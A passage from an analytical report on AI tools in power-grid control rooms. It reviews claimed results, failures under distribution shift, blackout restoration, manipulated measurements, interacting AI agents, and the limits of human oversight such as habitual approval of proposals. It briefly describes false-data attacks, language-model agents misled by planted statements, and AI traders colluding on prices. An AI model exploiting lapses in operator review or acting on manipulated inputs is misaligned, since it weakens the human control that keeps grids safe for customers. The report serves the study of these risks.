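|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinchang agent, pilot, June 2026 | Distribution; reverse flows | The agent; supervision unknown | Solar forecasts 97.2% accurate; local use of renewables up about 32% in a year | Xinhua, no source named |
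| Guangqing, Hangzhou, in use August 2026 | City grid; plans for shifting load | Operator (advice) | At least 30 minutes saved per plan; dispatch over three times as fast; supply capability up 18.2% | Shift leader and a control-centre manager, in 张 and colleagues |
| Xiong'an agent, trial since February 2026 | City grid; warnings and fault plans | Operator confirms (approval) | Over 20 abnormal events handled; 22 weak points found | Hebei Daily, in 李 |
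| Qihang, Jiaxing, in use July 2025 | Distribution; faults, tickets, calls | Operator (advice) | Search for information takes 30% less time; critical operations over 40% more efficient | A company operator, in China Daily |
| Yalong River model, since July 2026 | Power producer; river forecasts and output plans | Staff (advice) | Planning takes about 10 minutes, down from one to two hours | A company manager, in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) |
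| Yudian, Yunnan, reported June 2026 | Provincial grid; simulation | Staff (advice) | 1,000 times faster; error under 1.5% | The developer, in 贾 |
| Chatbot at PJM, pilot, 2024 | Transmission; searching manuals | Staff (advice) | Helpful but imperfect; no figure | PJM, in Walter and colleagues |

Nearly all the figures come from companies that built or bought the system, and none has a published baseline, so most are hard to interpret. The Yalong and Hangzhou figures for time saved are still plausible, because collecting data from several departments and comparing plans is slow work that software does well.

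The two speed figures from Hangzhou are consistent with each other. If Guangqing makes a task three times as fast and that saves 30 minutes, the task used to take 45 minutes and now takes 15. That saving could determine whether an operator relieves an overload in time. But the company has not published measurements of individual cases, and the two figures may not refer to the same task.

The 18.2% increase in supply capability would be the most valuable gain in the table, because it suggests that the same grid can serve more customers. It is also the hardest to believe without a definition of supply capability. Hangzhou's supply capacity grew by more than 30% in five years, according to 刘, or a little over 5% a year, so an 18.2% gain from software would equal more than three years of growth. Part of the gain may come from new lines and transformers, or the figure may cover only the areas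 where operators shifted load.

Jiaxing's figures show why time spent searching for information is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose an operator needs 30 minutes to deal with a fault and spends 10 of them looking things up. Cutting the search time by 30% saves three minutes, or a tenth of the total. Customers benefit only if their power comes back sooner, and those three minutes may not matter if a crew needs two hours to reach the broken line.

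An operator in Xiong'an told 李 that dealing with a fault that damages several lines at once could take from a few hours to more than ten by traditional means, while the agent delivers a plan within a minute. The comparison comes from a simulated fault, and the minute covers only the plan, whereas the hours cover dealing with the whole fault. The figure of more than 20 real events, roughly one a week, is better evidence that operators use the agent, but there is no count of the events in which the agent gave a poor plan or the operators ignored it.

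The rise of about 32% in Xinchang compares one year with another, so it may reflect hotter weather, which increases demand for cooling, or new batteries. If the rate is the share of the area's renewable power that customers there consume, it cannot exceed 100%, so it was at most 76% before the rise. At least 24% of that power would then have been leaving the area or going to waste. A county with less surplus would have less to gain. The accuracy of the solar forecasts does not show whether the agent's switching was safe.

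No public information shows whether Yudian's error of less than 1.5% is an average or a maximum. An error of that size could make the model miss an overload when a line is close to its limit, but it probably does little harm when the model only picks out future situations for closer review.

None of the accounts reports fewer or shorter outages, fewer breaches of the N-1 rule, or less money spent on redispatch with no loss of safety, which are the results that would matter most to customers. A company could measure some of this cheaply by having operators write down their own plan before they see the AI's, then simulating both plans and comparing the overloads that remain.

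### Effects on staffing

None of these accounts mentions a company cutting a control-room post or leaving a shift unstaffed, and the reports from Hangzhou, Xiong'an and Jiaxing name operators who work with the AI. This is weak evidence that no posts were cut, because news reports about a successful new system seldom discuss job cuts. The Xinchang report mentions no operator, which is equally weak evidence that nobody was on duty. Shift rosters from before and after the AI was introduced would show whether staffing changed, but the companies have not published them with their results.

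AI can also reduce the number of operators needed without anyone losing a job. Suppose a control room has 10 operators and its workload grows by 30%, as Hangzhou's supply capacity did. Without better tools, it might need 13. If AI lets the same 10 people handle the extra work, it has replaced three operators the company might otherwise have hired, but reports of job losses would not include them.

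AI creates some work too. PJM had a model that forecast its power exchanges with some of its neighbours exceptionally well, but volunteers had built it alongside their normal jobs. PJM abandoned it because no staff were available to check and maintain it. The Hangzhou company now has a team of AI specialists and a trainer for its robots. These jobs require different skills from an operator's, so operators whose posts disappeared would not necessarily get them.

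In Hangzhou, field work may change sooner than the control room. A driverless vehicle carrying a four-legged robot completes 18 inspection tasks in 20 minutes, half the time people needed. The company is also preparing a humanoid robot that has carried out switching operations in trials. One of the company's experts told 刘 that unmanned operation is the necessary path for the grid, but the report was mainly about machines like these, so the remark is weak evidence of a plan to remove operators from the control room.

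People in the Chinese energy industry expect humans to keep making the decisions, with AI assisting them, for a considerable time, according to 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026). Control rooms could still need fewer staff, since confirming finished plans may take fewer people than working them out.

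## Unfamiliar events, false data and interacting AI systems

Most results from working control rooms concern events that grid companies face every year, such as hot afternoons and tripped lines. An AI that handles these well can still fail when the grid enters a state unlike those in the AI's training data, when measurements are missing or false, or when other automated systems react to the AI's actions. Human operators also make mistakes in these conditions, and the official record of the 2003 blackout includes several.

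### When the grid no longer matches the training data

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Sometimes an input lies outside the range of the training data, like the very high loads at which the fitted voltage curve became inaccurate. The shift is harder to notice when the input looks normal but the grid has changed.

Suppose a developer trains a model of the two-line city only on days when both lines are in service. The model learns that the first line carries two-thirds of the power. At a load of 120 MW, it correctly predicts 80 MW on the first line and 40 MW on the second. Then the first line trips. The city still draws 120 MW, a load that appears many times in the training data, so the model still predicts 40 MW on the second line, which now carries all 120 MW.

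*Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) describes the same effect mathematically. An outage changes the equations that link loads to voltages, so a model fitted to the grid before the outage makes systematic errors afterwards. Telling the model which lines are in service does not by itself correct these errors.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Stiasny and colleagues (2026) measured how badly neural networks can perform in unfamiliar grid conditions. They trained eight networks to calculate power flows on a 14-node grid and tested them on 50 arrangements of its lines and several patterns of load. An answer counted as usable in practice if its voltages, line flows and power balance stayed within set tolerances. When only the lines changed, 10% to 22% of the answers were usable. When only the load patterns changed, at most 6% were. When both changed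 at once, as they do in a storm, none of the eight networks produced a usable answer.

The tolerances were generous, allowing errors in line flows about as large as a typical flow. But the neural networks were small, and no more than 19% of their answers were within the tolerances even when the training data included all 50 arrangements. The study is therefore better evidence of how accuracy falls when conditions differ from the training data than of what the best models can do.

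A model's voltage estimates can have a low average error and still give unusable line flows, because flows depend on small differences between voltages. If the angles at the two ends of a line differ by 2 degrees and the model estimates 2.5, both voltages are almost right, but the calculated flow is 25% too high.

Some newer designs perform much better. The model in *Loop-OPF* (2026), which uses a conventional solver, kept its error at or below 0.85% in tests that included outages absent from its training data. Two rival models had errors of 1.7% to 56%, although they were also given the changed grid layout. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes a system that proposes up to eight solutions and delivers only those that pass a conventional calculation. On grids of 400 to 1,000 nodes that were absent from its training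 data, it delivered solutions for 74 of 90 requests, and one or two extra outages hardly changed that result. It delivered nothing for the other requests, which is safer than a wrong answer but leaves the operator to find a solution.

Training on more varied data is a less dependable solution. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026), training on three grids of 30 to 118 nodes did not close the gap in accuracy on an unseen grid of 500 nodes, and randomly removing lines and generators during training made the results worse. In *BOOST-RPF* (2026), a simple linear approximation did about as well as neural networks on an unfamiliar distribution grid. In *LUMINA* (2026), errors rose with load in every design, and violations were concentrated at nodes with many connections. A wrong switching action at such a node can affect many lines.

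### Why a model's confidence can mislead

Many models attach a probability to their answer, and an operator might reasonably expect it to drop in an unfamiliar situation. Often it does not. A neural network that chooses among actions gives each one a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so if one score is well above the rest, that action gets a high probability even when none of the actions would work. The scores continue whatever trend the network learned, even outside the range of its training data. Suppose a network trained on line flows of 70 to 100 MW has learned to score redispatch above a topology action by 0.1 for each megawatt above 80. It then gives redispatch a probability of 73% at 90 MW, 88% at 100 MW and 99.9% at 150 MW, although it has no training data for flows above 100 MW.

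Developers can check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. About nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Passing this check on ordinary days doesn't show that the model's confidence will be reliable in unfamiliar events. Disagreement among several models is a useful warning, but models trained on the same records have the same gaps and may make the same mistake.

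### Restoring the grid after a blackout

A blackout is one of the situations least like normal operation. Operators restore power by first using black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid, and then reconnecting customers in blocks small enough for the running plants to supply. Grid companies plan this in advance, but their plans depend on certain equipment working.

A blackout on 25 February 2025 covered more than 90% of Chile. Velar reports in *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* that several black-start plants failed to synchronise with the grid. Several of the centres in charge of regional restoration lost their SCADA, and one of the largest transmission companies was without it for three hours. Restoring 90% of regulated demand still took only nine hours, and the rest followed within 24 hours.

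When a plant they were counting on fails to start, operators must find another power source and another route. Without SCADA, they have to telephone the substations to learn which switches are open. A crew may have to inspect a line before anyone energises it, because a line that tripped without damage can look the same on a screen as one lying on the ground.

Priorities for restoring power also change during a blackout. Energetski Portal, a regional energy news site, reports that Chile's major hospitals and prisons had backup generators, while the Santiago metro, which carries more than two million passengers a day, had to evacuate its trains. A hospital with a day's fuel can wait longer than one whose generator has just failed. An operator learns of the failure from a phone call, and a priority list written in advance would not include it.

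The International Energy Agency (IEA) credits Spain's fast recovery in 2025 partly to established procedures and to power from France and Morocco. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC (2017) devoted a separate study to how companies would restore the grid without SCADA or an energy management system, including their backup power, analysis and training. An AI that gets all its data from SCADA would be of little use in that situation.

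Tests of AI on restoration have so far used a much simpler problem. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, tested a group of language-model agents on 25 simulated outages on each of three networks. At each step the agents could reconnect a load, repair a line, close a switch to another route or start a local generator. Ordinary software listed the permitted actions. The agents, which used GPT-5.4, combined these actions into plans, and a power-flow program simulated each plan. The system then carried out the first action of the best plan and repeated the process.

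The score was the restored load, weighted by priority. With ten actions allowed, the averages were:

| Method | 33 nodes | 69 nodes | 118 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents | 2.82 | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Tree search without a language model | 2.73 | 3.01 | 2.47 |
| Reinforcement learning (actor-critic) | 2.02 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Reinforcement learning (DQN) | 1.94 | 2.24 | 1.98 |

Although the language-model agents had no training for the task, they restored 34% to 63% more than the agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their lead over tree search was smaller, reaching 31% on the largest network but shrinking to under 4% when 15 actions were allowed.

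These are good results for choosing the order of work once the facts are known. But the simulator supplied the exact state of the network, and every repair took one action and succeeded. The simulator also undid any action that broke a voltage or line limit, but a real operator cannot undo the energising of a damaged cable. The agents received fixed numerical priorities at the start. Chowdhury and Li did not have operators attempt the same outages, so the test cannot show whether the agents plan better than people.

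More realistic training would need a more realistic simulator. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review of restoration methods, notes that an accurate model of the real system is hard to obtain.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power, some for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start to northern Ohio. FirstEnergy ran the grid there, and MISO was its reliability coordinator. Both had computers that should have warned them, but the warnings failed at each organization for different reasons.

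| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimation gives a result with a large error |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected it, but leaves the automatic runs switched off |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's control room receives its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring grid company, AEP, phones about a line that tripped and reconnected |
| 14:54 | FirstEnergy's backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one |
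| 15:05 | First 345-kilovolt line trips, at 44% of its rating |
| 15:32 | Second line trips, at 88% |
| 15:41 | Third line trips, at 93% of its emergency rating |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimation and contingency analysis run automatically again |
| 16:06 | A heavily overloaded fourth line trips and the cascade begins |

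The first three lines were within their ratings. They tripped because trees beneath them had grown too tall.

MISO's trouble began when its computer model showed an Indiana line as connected although it was out of service, so the calculated flows did not match the measured ones. The analyst corrected the entry but forgot to restart the automatic runs and went to lunch. By the time someone noticed, at about 14:40, another line had tripped and the model still showed it as connected. An operator mistakenly said that this line was in service, and engineers spent about 20 minutes trying to make the calculation work on that assumption. A phone call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, established that the line was out.

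At FirstEnergy, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. The control software then moved to the backup server as designed, but the stalled program moved with it, and the backup also failed. Screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds. The computer staff received automatic messages about the servers and restarted one at 15:08, but they did not tell the operators or check with them that the alarms worked.

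The operators had no indication that the alarms had stopped working, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was healthy. When AEP called about a line at 14:32, they had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. They also received calls from a nuclear plant, MISO and PJM. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm system.

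### Whether an AI would have known more

An AI that relied on FirstEnergy's alarms would have had no more information than the operators, but one with direct access to the SCADA measurements could have had much more, because most of the control system was still collecting valid data. The flow on the first line must have fallen to zero at 15:05, and a program that compared each set of measurements with the previous one would have detected the drop.

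That program could have been a few lines of ordinary code rather than an AI, but FirstEnergy's software had no function to warn that the alarm system had stopped responding. An AI would have had to run on a separate computer to keep working while FirstEnergy's servers were down, from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59.

At MISO, an AI that depended on state estimation would have had no reliable input for most of the afternoon. A neural network that replaced state estimation might have been worse. When the conventional program failed, the engineers knew something was wrong, whereas a network, like the fitted voltage curve, could have returned plausible but wrong voltages.

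Even with perfect measurements, no AI could have predicted the first three trips from the loads on the lines, because SCADA does not monitor nearby trees. But contingency analysis could have shown at 15:05 that the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. By 15:46, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the only possible remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, and it may already have been too late. The earlier warning would have given operators up to 41 minutes to act. It is uncertain whether they would have cut off that many customers on an AI's advice with no alarm on their own screens.

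### Manipulated measurements

The failures of 2003 were accidents, but someone can also falsify measurements deliberately and try to make them look normal. State estimation catches many wrong readings because they disagree with the others, as in the substation where 123 MW flowed in and only 120 MW flowed out. It can miss false readings that are consistent with each other.

Security researchers showed in 2009 that an attacker with detailed knowledge of a grid and access to enough meters could shift the estimated state without triggering the usual check for bad data. Later studies found that small, deliberate changes to the input can also mislead trained models that are accurate on genuine data. These were mostly simulations, and they often assumed the attacker knew more about the grid or the model than an outsider normally would.

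Any error in the estimated state carries over to an AI that reads it. A second model can check for tampering, but it learns from known examples, so a new method of tampering is another case of distribution shift. Language-model agents are also vulnerable through the outage requests and other documents they read, where a false statement can do the same damage as a false measurement.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. In all four, it found no adequate guarantees of safety under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate manipulation.

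The best protection is often a source of information that does not pass through the same computers, such as a crew at the substation or a neighbouring utility's meters. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received correct information by phone from such sources, but they believed their screens instead.

### Automated systems that react to one another

An AI can have correct data on a familiar grid and still cause trouble if another system responds to the same problem. Suppose a line between two grid companies is 20 MW over its limit, and each company has an AI that redispatches power plants every five minutes. Each AI cuts the flow by 20 MW, which leaves the line 20 MW below its limit. Both then detect unused capacity and restore the cheaper dispatch, so the line is overloaded again. Two human operators would probably agree by phone on who should act.

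Even simple devices can interact badly, as in Spain, where automatic load shedding helped push the voltage higher. AI could add systems that change their behaviour more often and less predictably.

Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to measure what happens as such systems spread. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* models the grid as a game in which some players decide how much power to generate, and others, called load aggregators, supply groups of customers and decide how much to consume. The paper calls all of them operators, but they are closer to companies in an electricity market than to people in a control room.

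In each of 1,000 rounds, the program picks one player at random, who may change its decision unless a simulated network fault has cut it off. Its payoff u depends on its own costs or revenue, minus a large penalty if total generation and consumption do not match. The chance that it picks action a is

Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(a′)), summed over all the actions a′ open to it

T sets how strongly the player prefers better actions. If there are two actions and T times the difference in their payoffs is 5, the player chooses the worse one 0.67% of the time, or about seven times in 1,000 turns.

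The team gave the AI players one of four advantages that AI might bring. They considered every possible action instead of only small changes to what they were already doing, got more turns, lost their connection half as often, or chose the best action more reliably. The team increased the number of AI players from one to twelve of each type and ran 50 simulations per setting. It measured what it calls social welfare, the benefit to all players minus their costs and the penalty for imbalance. The best possible value is close to zero.

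Only the wider choice of actions caused a decline. With one or three AI players of each type, welfare rose steadily and ended at about −15,000 on average. With six or more, welfare rose faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell towards about −4.5 million, and those that reached that level tended to stay there.

The cause was the size of the mistakes. A player limited to small changes makes small mistakes, which the next player can correct, but a player that can take any action will occasionally make a very large mistake that the next player may be unable to offset.

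The paper does not state how many runs slid, and its welfare scale cannot be converted into megawatts or money, so the practical size of the effect is unknown. The model leaves out line overloads and cascading outages, and the team could not fully reproduce the published results of the earlier model on which it is based. The AI players with a wide choice behave just like the ordinary players in that earlier model, and the "human" players are a restricted version of them, so the result is about wide choice combined with occasional bad decisions, whether humans or AI make them. The team tested each advantage separately and never tried an AI with both a wide choice and better judgement, which is presumably what a grid company would want to buy.

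RAND's popular summary partly attributes the decline to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the AI's moves. The simulated players do not interpret anyone's moves, so the study provides no evidence for this. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a central authority able to coordinate several players at once might undo the damage. Real grids already have such an authority, in the grid company's control room or at the reliability coordinator, so the result is more relevant to markets and to thousands of small devices than to a single AI at an operator's desk.

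Limiting the AI players to small changes made the grid stable, but welfare then settled at about −970,000, well below the −15,000 reached with a few unrestricted AI players. Such a limit can therefore prevent some large improvements as well as large mistakes.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how AI agents in a future grid might all trade in the same direction, keep prices high without an explicit agreement, or make the market chaotic. These are scenarios, not experiments. The first would occur if, for example, 20,000 home batteries of 5 kW each started charging in the same minute in response to the same low price. They would add 100 MW of demand, as much as one line in the two-line example can carry.

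### Comparing AI with operators

People also fail in rare events, and the 2003 blackout provides considerable evidence for supporters of automation. An analyst forgot to restart a program, an operator was wrong about a line, and the computer staff did not report a fault. FirstEnergy ran no contingency analysis after it lost a large power plant at 13:31, and did not routinely run such studies. Software could have prevented or caught most of these errors, and nearly all of it would have been ordinary software.

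The same investigation shows that operators did well when their tools worked. At about 15:33, an AEP operator identified an overload that would occur if a particular line tripped, and asked PJM to arrange relief. That line later set off the cascade. At FirstEnergy, an operator was worried about low voltage as early as 13:13 and phoned one plant after another for support. The two control rooms seem to have differed largely in the information they had.

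However, one blackout cannot provide an error rate. Investigators study blackouts that happened and rarely report on those that operators prevented. Test results for AI tend to have the opposite bias, because developers choose the events and the simulator.

A fair test should compare AI alone, operators alone and operators who use the AI. The test events should include frozen alarms, a wrong line status and a black-start plant that fails, along with ordinary afternoons when the right decision is to do nothing. All three groups should have the same chance to ask people in the field, and the organisers should record how long each group took to notice the problem.

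The combination of operators and AI is the hardest of the three to predict. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous events, operators miss 20 and the AI misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, and the operators act whenever the AI is right, together they miss only 2. But if 8 of the AI's 10 misses come from false data that also mislead the operators, together they miss at least 8. In that case, a separate source of measurements would improve safety more than a better AI.

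## How well people can supervise an AI operator

A grid company that lets an AI prepare or carry out actions needs someone to catch the AI's mistakes. This is usually the operator, and EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI. To stop a mistake, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide in time and be able to intervene. The chances multiply, so an operator who succeeds at these steps 90%, 80%, 80% and 95% of the time stops only about 55% of the mistakes.

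### The four steps under approval and automatic operation

Suppose one of the two lines to the city is out of service, but the grid model still shows it as connected, as MISO's model did with an Indiana line in 2003. The city imports 80 MW over the other line and gets 20 MW from an expensive local plant. With both lines in service, the city could safely import all 100 MW, so the AI would shut the plant down. But this would load the one working line to its limit and leave the city with no local supply if that line failed.

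The clue is a zero reading on the second line's meter. The operator has to notice it, work out that the line is out and the meter is working, decide to keep the plant running, and make sure it does.

| Step | Approval | Supervised automatic operation |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The proposal appears on the screen, but the operator has to find the error in it | Nothing prompts the operator, who has to spot the action among everything else |
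| Understanding | The operator needs to know the state of the grid and the reason for the proposal | The operator also needs to know what the AI has already done and will do next |
| Deciding in time | The action waits, but an overload may not | The action takes effect unless the operator is faster |
| Intervening | Withholding approval stops the action | The operator has to stop the AI, undo its action and take over |

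If an AI's order to shut down a plant needs approval, the plant keeps running while the operator hesitates, whereas under supervised automatic operation it shuts down unless the operator intervenes in time. Pressing a stop button afterwards prevents further orders but does not restart the plant, which could take hours. On the day of the Spanish blackout, the quickest spare plant in the south needed an hour and a half to start.

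An operator usually has time to review a single proposal from the AI. One operations manual used in a simulator allows 15 minutes to correct dangerously low voltage and 30 minutes to correct dangerously high voltage. But nobody could have usefully reviewed a proposal in the last 90 seconds before the Spanish grid collapsed. When the AI has to act that fast, people can supervise it only by deciding beforehand what it may do.

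### Loss of awareness and loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. It considers operators who monitor an automatic process and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and diagnosing the fault requires understanding the process. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators brought an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with very few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. An operator out of practice at voltage control might similarly switch a reactor in, find the voltage too low, and switch it out again.

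Automation also tends to take over the easy parts of a job and leave the hard ones to people. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that a person needs time to switch from watching to controlling, and may not have it in an emergency.

Grid operators are particularly vulnerable to losing their skills because they rely on recognising patterns from earlier events. Suppose a control room with six shift teams has 60 overloads a year, so each team handles ten. If an AI takes over all but two a year, each team handles one every three years, and it will probably be one of the hardest. Operators who learned the job before the AI arrived may cope for a while, but their successors would never have had the practice.

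Operators can lose situational awareness much faster, within a single shift. Situational awareness means knowing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that uses rules to make recommendations. When the expert system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control people had kept made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively taking in information.

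This is a reason to distinguish between an AI that advises operators and one that writes orders for them to approve. An operator who only has to judge finished orders may start to lose situational awareness, even though no order is carried out without their approval.

The supervisor has to keep track of the automation as well as the grid. In slides from 2000, Endsley cites an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A control room operator could make a similar mistake by believing that an AI was only proposing actions when it was set to carry them out.

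Trainers can measure operators' awareness of the grid in a simulator. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes sessions with four power companies at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). The trainer periodically asked operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated their answers from 1 to 5. The ratings missed some of the operators' thinking, because the operators were already planning what to do. An earlier PNNL project estimated awareness at each point in a simulated emergency by analysing operators' conversations. A company could use either method to compare the awareness of a shift that runs the grid with that of a shift that watches an AI run it.

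### Automation bias and habitual approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect an operator who is fully alert and has all the necessary information on the screen.

The evidence of automation bias is weaker for experts than for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker bias, and they include all four that found none.

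This is encouraging for control rooms, since operators know their grid and face the consequences. But most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, which is harder than judging what is already visible. Operators also have to make predictions whenever they assess a contingency.

Experts also take shortcuts when there is too much to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers who oversee AI agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing a set of tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. An operator might likewise assume that a proposal is safe because its power-flow simulation shows no violation. In the example of the city, the simulation would have shown no violation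 because it used the same wrong line status.

Over time, even careful operators can start approving proposals out of habit. Each correct proposal gives them a reason to check the next one a little less closely. Because the checks almost never find anything, skipping one has no visible consequence and frees time for other work. After some months, the company's records would still include a person's approval for every action, although hardly anyone was reviewing the proposals.

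NERC is a founding member of SAFERai.power, an initiative led by the research institute EPRI to assess the risks of AI before power companies use it in critical grid operations. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative will produce a framework of risk scenarios, levels of autonomy and guardrails, and an open-source assessment toolkit. If the scenarios include people approving an AI's proposals out of habit, companies would have a common way to assess that risk.

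### Time and errors in two illustrative cases

Suppose an AI makes 30 proposals an hour and a proper review takes two minutes. Reviewing them all would take the operator the whole hour, leaving no time for alarms, phone calls or thinking ahead. An operator who can spare only 15 minutes an hour can either spend 30 seconds on each proposal or review seven properly and approve the other 23 without checking them.

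Even a slightly lower number causes delays, because proposals do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review starts is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

Here s is the review time and ρ is the share of the hour that reviews take up. At 20 proposals an hour, the average wait is 2 minutes. At 27 an hour, it is 9 minutes, which is most of the time available to correct a dangerously low voltage. At 30 an hour, the queue keeps growing. Waits would be longer in practice, since one disturbance can produce many proposals at once.

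For the second case, suppose 10 of 10,000 proposals are wrong, and the operator catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects 1% of the good ones.

| | Operator rejects | Operator approves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong proposals | 6 | 4 |
| 9,990 good proposals | About 100 | About 9,890 |

The human reviewer stops 6 errors, misses 4 and blocks about 100 good actions. Only about one rejection in 18 is correct, and a reviewer who learns this from experience will object less often.

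Leaving aside the operator's time, the review is worthwhile if a wrong action does more than about 17 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That is plausible if the wrong action cuts power to a hospital and the blocked one would have saved a little money on redispatch, but less plausible if the good actions relieve dangerous overloads.

Reviewing the AI's proposals also takes a lot of the operator's time. At two minutes each, 10,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about 56 hours for each error stopped. A wrong proposal turns up once every 33 hours of continuous review, or roughly once in four eight-hour shifts. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, but their rarity probably makes them harder for a person to spot.

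### Experiments with grid operators

There are few experiments on how grid operators use AI, and they are small. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a single pilot participant at PNNL. In a replica of a control room, the participant solved seven problems on a 118-node test grid, with and without a neural network that recommended remedies. The manual with the 15- and 30-minute limits comes from this experiment.

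The table compares the first attempt without the tool to the attempt that used it. The change score measures how much the participant altered the grid, and lower is better.

| Problem | Time without tool (s) | Time with tool (s) | Change score without | Change score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage, north | 591 | 0 (from memory) | 2 | 1 |
| Easy: high voltage, west | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
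| Easy: overloaded lines | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Medium: overload, south | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Medium: voltage collapse, west | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard: possible blackout | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The participant was slower with the tool in four of the seven problems and changed the grid more in four. The tool had no statistically significant effect on time. The participant also learned the problems along the way. Three repeat attempts without the tool took 150 to 194 seconds, compared with 462 to 591 seconds for the earlier attempts. The figures therefore can't show whether the tool helps operators in general.

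The participant's comments are more useful. The participant did not trust the tool too much, rating it between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 in five of the seven problems, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. The low ratings were justified because the tool identified places by node number, while operators know substations by name, and it recommended load shedding too often. The participant solved the problems without cutting off any customers, and reported that interpreting the tool's advice took longer than carrying out a solution without it.

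Distrust can also make an operator ignore good advice. In the southern overload, the participant checked the tool's recommendation more often and took almost twice as long, but ended with half the change score. Practice probably explains part of the lower score, because a repeat attempt without the tool scored 285. Trust in the tool did not rise even when its advice was good.

In another case, a trial run in the simulator removed every violation in the western voltage problem. The participant then left out one action, switching a reactor, when carrying out the plan on the main console. The participant was convinced that the other actions would be enough, but some violations remained. An AI that executed approved plans exactly would have avoided this error.

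The Dutch-German grid company TenneT uses an AI tool, GridOptions, that advises operators on how to prevent overloads up to 24 hours ahead. It shows several strategies with the evidence for and against each, which is meant to discourage operators from simply accepting or rejecting one answer. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed, though four asked for some help. The average score was 90 out of 100, while trust in AI tools averaged 69.

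Three of the eight also rated the workload as practically zero and the ease of use as 92 out of 100. Viebahn and colleagues had picked two of these three because they had done very well in the first test. More importantly, as the researchers acknowledge, the tool never gave a poor recommendation during the tests. The study therefore shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

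*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports on later sessions at TenneT, in which operators thought aloud to show how they reason. The sessions found that time pressure rises and uncertainty falls as the moment of action approaches. The paper proposes a different way for the operator and the AI to work together at each stage. A day ahead, they would compare plans for different weather forecasts. After an unexpected outage, the operator would tell the AI which region to search and give it less than five minutes. This would keep the operator actively involved, which the findings of Endsley and Kiris support, but the design has not yet been tested.

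None of these studies gives a real figure to replace the 60% in the calculation above. The EU project AI4REALNET could help. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, with protocols for workload and trust and programs that simulate failures and cyberattacks.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

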